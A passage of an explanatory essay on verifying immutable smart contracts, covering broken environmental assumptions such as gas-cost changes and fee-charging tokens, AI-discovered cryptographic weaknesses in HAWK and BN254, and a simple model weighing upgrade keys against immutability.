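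None of this helps when the description misleads both models. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and another gives 1, 3, 4, because it drops every number that occurs twice. If both models' specifications follow the first reading, they will be equivalent, and every test derived from them will pass. TiCoder looks for inputs on which several generated programs disagree and has the user pick the right result. In a study with 15 professional developers, they correctly judged 84% of the generated code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. But TiCoder finds no disagreement if every program follows the same reading. A developer can guard against that by writing down a few expected results by hand before looking at any generated specification.

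## What changes when the software cannot be patched

Tests before deployment check a specification under the conditions at the time, but an immutable contract may hold money for many years afterwards. The fourth premise of the safety argument is that the assumptions about the environment are true and remain true. If one of them fails, the proof is still valid, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the deployed contract.

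### Cheaper instructions and tokens with fees

A network upgrade can change how much gas an instruction uses. The engineers who verified Ethereum's deposit contract had to guard against increases in gas costs, but decreases can also do harm. When a Solidity contract sends ether with the built-in `transfer` command, the recipient's code gets only 2,300 gas. Writing to storage used to take at least 5,000 gas, so developers assumed that a recipient could not change any stored data during a payment. Ethereum's Constantinople upgrade, planned for January 2019, would have cut the gas cost of a repeated write to the same slot within one transaction to 200.

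Suppose that a contract holds many people's deposits and splits each one between two addresses in a stored proportion. An attacker who controls both addresses of a 10-ether deposit could then do the following in one transaction:

1. The attacker sets the first address's share to 100%, which is the first write to that slot.
2. The attacker requests the payout. The contract marks the deposit as paid and sends 10 ether to the first address.
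3. The first address's code runs and sets its share to 0%. At the old price it would have run out of gas.
4. The contract works out the second address's share as 100% and sends it 10 ether of other people's money.

The auditing firm ChainSecurity identified the danger, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Security*, a list of notices, dates the warning to 15 January 2019. Ethereum's developers postponed the upgrade and removed the price change. A proof that relied on the 2,300-gas limit would have been valid but useless after the upgrade. A proof that assumes the recipient's code can do anything, like the one for the 86-byte contract, doesn't need the limit. Anyone attempting such a proof for this payout contract would have failed, and would have found the fault before deployment.

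Tokens can break assumptions in a similar way. A vault's proof may assume that when a user deposits 100 tokens, 100 tokens arrive. If the token's contract keeps a 1% fee on each transfer, only 99 arrive. After a hundred deposits, the vault owes 10,000 tokens and holds 9,900, so the last person to withdraw gets nothing. The fee may start long after the proof is written, because some tokens are upgradeable and others have a fee that their issuer can switch on. The vault's developer can avoid the assumption by having the contract compare its balance before and after each transfer and credit the user with only the difference.

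### HAWK and the weaknesses nobody has named

A contract cannot check at run time whether a mathematical problem is still hard, and estimates of a problem's difficulty can change suddenly. HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and gave the model little technical help.

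HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but not whether such a symmetry could be found. Claude found one, which reduced the work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but users would have to double the key size to get the security they expected, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

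The attack became public on 28 July 2026. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement. Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, so they had more than 17 hours to consider it. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) notes that NIST's status page records the withdrawal as voluntary. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no harm. If a manufacturer had already written a HAWK check into a chip's permanent memory to decide which software the chip may run, the withdrawal would not have changed the chip.

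A developer also needs to know whether a reported weakness is real. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a small key and see it succeed. Claude's improved attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher needs far too much computation to run. Claude found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) suggests Lean proofs for such cases. An attack's specification can be faulty, just as a contract's can, and the article warns that an expert still has to check how the theorem is stated.

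On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. However, they had planned to switch to those standards in several years and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

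Weak cryptography differs from the gas example, where the assumption was true but an upgrade could make it false. The ε that limits an attacker's advantage in a computational proof is a fixed number that already accounts for programs nobody has written yet, so a discovery only corrects people's estimate of it. A contract that relied on weak cryptography was therefore never as safe as its users thought, even when nobody could have attacked it.

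The secrecy gives developers little to act on. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies did not say whether elliptic curves are affected. It also contrasts two US notices of 2 December. Three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The owner of an upgradeable contract can prepare a replacement while waiting for details.

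BN254 declined more slowly at first. After the curve lost its 128-bit rating, Zellic's *BN254 security level*, a note in an audit report, warned that further research might weaken it again. Zcash, a privacy-focused currency, had already moved to another curve, BLS12-381. *Why BN254, and when to switch off it* describes the plan protocol designers had settled on, which was to use BN254 for the time being, move to BLS12-381 next, and adopt lattice-based cryptography once quantum computers became a credible threat.

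The second step of that plan is now in doubt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) reports that on 6 December, the day the Ethereum Foundation warned about BN254, Buterin wrote that nation-states might be able to break BLS12-381 and that it was no longer in a "comfortable security range". Ethereum's validators, the computers that propose and approve blocks, sign with this curve, and the network has not chosen a successor. Days earlier, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) reported that Drake expected AI-assisted attacks on the cryptography of Bitcoin and Ethereum between 2027 and 2028. Ethereum's replacement was due in mid-2028. A developer who had used a contract's only upgrade to move to BLS12-381 would now need a second one.

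### An upgrade key against immutability

Whoever can replace a contract's code can repair such failures, but can also steal the money or lose the key to a thief. A simple model compares the two risks. Let

- p be the chance that the contract has a remaining flaw that somebody exploits,
- r be the share of the resulting loss that a patch would avert,
- q be the chance that somebody abuses the upgrade key.

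Suppose that an exploited flaw or an abused key costs users everything, and ignore the small chance of both. As a share of the money in the contract, the expected loss is p if the contract is immutable and p(1 − r) + q if it has a key. Immutability is better when p is smaller than p(1 − r) + q, which simplifies to

q > p × r.

The numbers below are illustrative, with q = 1% and r = 60%.

| | p = 2% | p = 1% |
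|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if immutable | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Expected loss with a key | 0.8% + 1% = 1.8% | 0.4% + 1% = 1.4% |
| Better choice | the key | immutability |

The two choices are equal at p = q ÷ r, which is about 1.7%.

A proof can change whether a contract should keep its key by lowering p, but it lowers only the part of p that comes from code violating the stated property. It does not reduce the chance of a missing rule in the specification, a mismatch between model and bytecode, or a failed assumption. For example, suppose two contracts each have p = 3% and p × r = 1.8%, so both should keep a key. In the first, 2.5 points of p come from code errors that a proof would exclude. After the proof, p is 0.5% and p × r is 0.3%, which favors immutability. In the second, only 1 point comes from such errors. After an equally valid proof, p is still 2% and p × r is 1.2%, so the contract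 should keep its key.

The value of r also depends on the kind of flaw. A thief who drains a contract in a single transaction leaves little for a patch to save, whereas a public warning about a weak curve may give the owners of an upgradeable contract weeks to replace the curve. Some damage cannot be patched at all. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, reports that Zcash fixed a bug that could have let people create counterfeit coins, but could not prove that nobody had already done so.

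A time-lock lowers both the key's expected cost and its benefit. If users can leave during the delay and save 80% of their money from an abused key, the expected cost falls from 1% to 0.2%. The delay also holds up repairs, so suppose r falls to 30%. With p = 1%, the key now averts losses of 0.3% and costs 0.2%, which reverses the earlier verdict for that case.

Nobody can measure p well. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of verified contracts have an exploitable flaw would take about 300 comparable contracts without a single flaw, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Few verified contracts are similar enough to be counted together this way. An absence of thefts is also weak evidence that a contract has no flaw, since DAI's fundamental equation was false for years before a prover exposed the error. The value of p depends on the attackers as well as the code. Past thefts mostly reflect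 what human attackers could find, so they understate what attackers with current language models can do.

People can estimate q from past key thefts, but q depends on who holds the key and how they store it. The model is therefore most useful for identifying what people disagree about. Someone who wants to give up the key has to argue that p is below q ÷ r, and a machine-checked proof supports only part of that argument.

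### Buterin's verified core and Galois's case against patching

Buterin's *A shallow dive into formal verification* (May 2026, reposted in translation by ChainCatcher) describes a growing practice among Ethereum developers of writing programs directly in bytecode, assembly or Lean and proving them correct in Lean. He argues that this, done well, produces code that is both fast and much safer. According to BlockBeats' *Vitalik* (2026), Buterin wants a secure core that includes Ethereum, surrounded by less trusted programs that run in sandboxes with few permissions. Bankless expects a similar outcome, with machine-checked consensus rules, bridges, wallets and token accounting at the center and faster-changing code around them.

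In terms of the model, Buterin's design chooses between immutable and replaceable code separately for each part. Suppose a vault's accounting is immutable and verified, while a replaceable contract chooses investments and can never touch more than 10% of the money. If q is 1%, abuse of that contract's key loses an average of 0.1% of the money instead of 1%. The core then needs a proof of a short property, that the outer contract cannot exceed its limit, and the team can repair the outer contract as often as it likes.

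Code with few permissions can still cause a lot of damage. A contract that only reports prices never handles money, but a lender that relies on a false price can lose most of its funds. The core's proof therefore has to cover everything the core accepts from outside, including numbers.

In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the formal verification company Galois argues that developers should prove critical components correct before release, even in software that can be patched, and calls such a proof "the last patch you need". In one month, Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois considers this alarming because attackers can use the same models and need only one bug, whereas defenders must find them all. If a program has 100 undiscovered bugs and attackers have an independent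 1% chance of exploiting each before a patch arrives, the chance that they exploit at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The argument for proving code correct before release is strong, especially for immutable code, which cannot be fixed later. The phrase about the last patch goes too far. A proof can eliminate whole classes of bugs, as Galois also says, but a verified privacy contract that used BN254 would have needed another patch in December 2026.

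Faster attackers raise p, which favors keeping a key, but they also leave less time for repairs, which lowers r and favors immutability. If p doubles from 1% to 2% while r halves from 60% to 30%, p × r stays at 0.6%. The net effect depends on whether defenders can use the same models to write and deploy a patch before attackers act.

### Protection without patches

Developers of immutable contracts still have several ways to limit a loss, but they have to build most of them in before deployment.

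A deposit cap limits how much money the contract accepts, which reduces the amount at stake but leaves p unchanged. Its invariant, that total deposits never exceed C, is short and easy for a prover to handle. A low cap can also make an attack unprofitable. An attacker who has to spend about $100,000, as Anthropic did on HAWK, would lose money by robbing a contract that holds $50,000. But if the contract is widely copied, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can recover the cost many times. The cap has to count tokens that arrive without a deposit, such as the donation in the vault attack. It also does not protect a lender elsewhere that accepts the vault's shares as collateral.

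In a staged launch, the cap rises over time and the developers may keep an upgrade key until the last stage. Time without an incident is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. If p is the chance of a flaw at launch and each month somebody would expose an existing flaw with probability d, then after n quiet months the chance that a flaw remains is

p(1 − d)ⁿ ÷ (p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p).

With p = 5% and d = 20%, both again illustrative, six quiet months lower the chance to about 1.4%. That is below the 1.7% break-even point between keeping the key and immutability, so the developers could now give up the key. The calculation is too optimistic if a thief finds the flaw early and waits for the cap to rise, because d is then smaller than it seems. A reward for reporting bugs helps most if it is large compared with what a thief could take during the early stages. Quiet months are also weak evidence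 about assumptions that may fail years later.

A pause window lets somebody stop the contract, but only for a period after launch. A thief with the pause key can freeze the money but not take it, so users risk less than with an upgrade key. Developers can limit the harm further by proving that every pause ends within, say, seven days. However, the pause period had already expired for Balancer's worst-hit pools when the attack came, and by then they also held a great deal of money. A window that closes after a few months helps with coding errors that show up early. It does not help with a change in gas prices or a new attack on a curve, which become more likely the longer a contract runs. Developers who expect such changes could let the power to pause new deposits last indefinitely, since whoever holds it cannot trap money that is already inside.

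Once an immutable contract is unsafe, the remaining option is migration, in which users withdraw their money and deposit it in a new contract. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports that about 5,150 ether left Tornado Cash in the first three hours after the warning, less than 2% of the roughly 306,000 in its four pools. Users had to make a separate withdrawal for each deposit and watch for fake recovery services. A public warning can also alert attackers, and some users may never see it.

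Migration works only if users can always withdraw their money without anyone's permission. Solvency does not guarantee this, as the theorem about the 86-byte contract showed. A developer who plans to give up all other powers should therefore prove separately that an entitled user's withdrawal succeeds, under stated assumptions about gas. Tornado Cash shows that withdrawals also need sound cryptography. Its withdrawals depend on zero-knowledge proofs, and if an attacker forged one, the contract could not tell the forged withdrawal from an honest one.

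If a device's signature check can't be patched after deployment, its maker has to plan for a broken signature scheme in advance. The maker can require two signatures based on different mathematics before the device accepts new software. An attacker then has to break both schemes, as an eavesdropper on Signal's handshake does. If each scheme had a 5% chance of failing during the device's life and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The true figure is probably higher, because the same AI models now search for weaknesses in both schemes.
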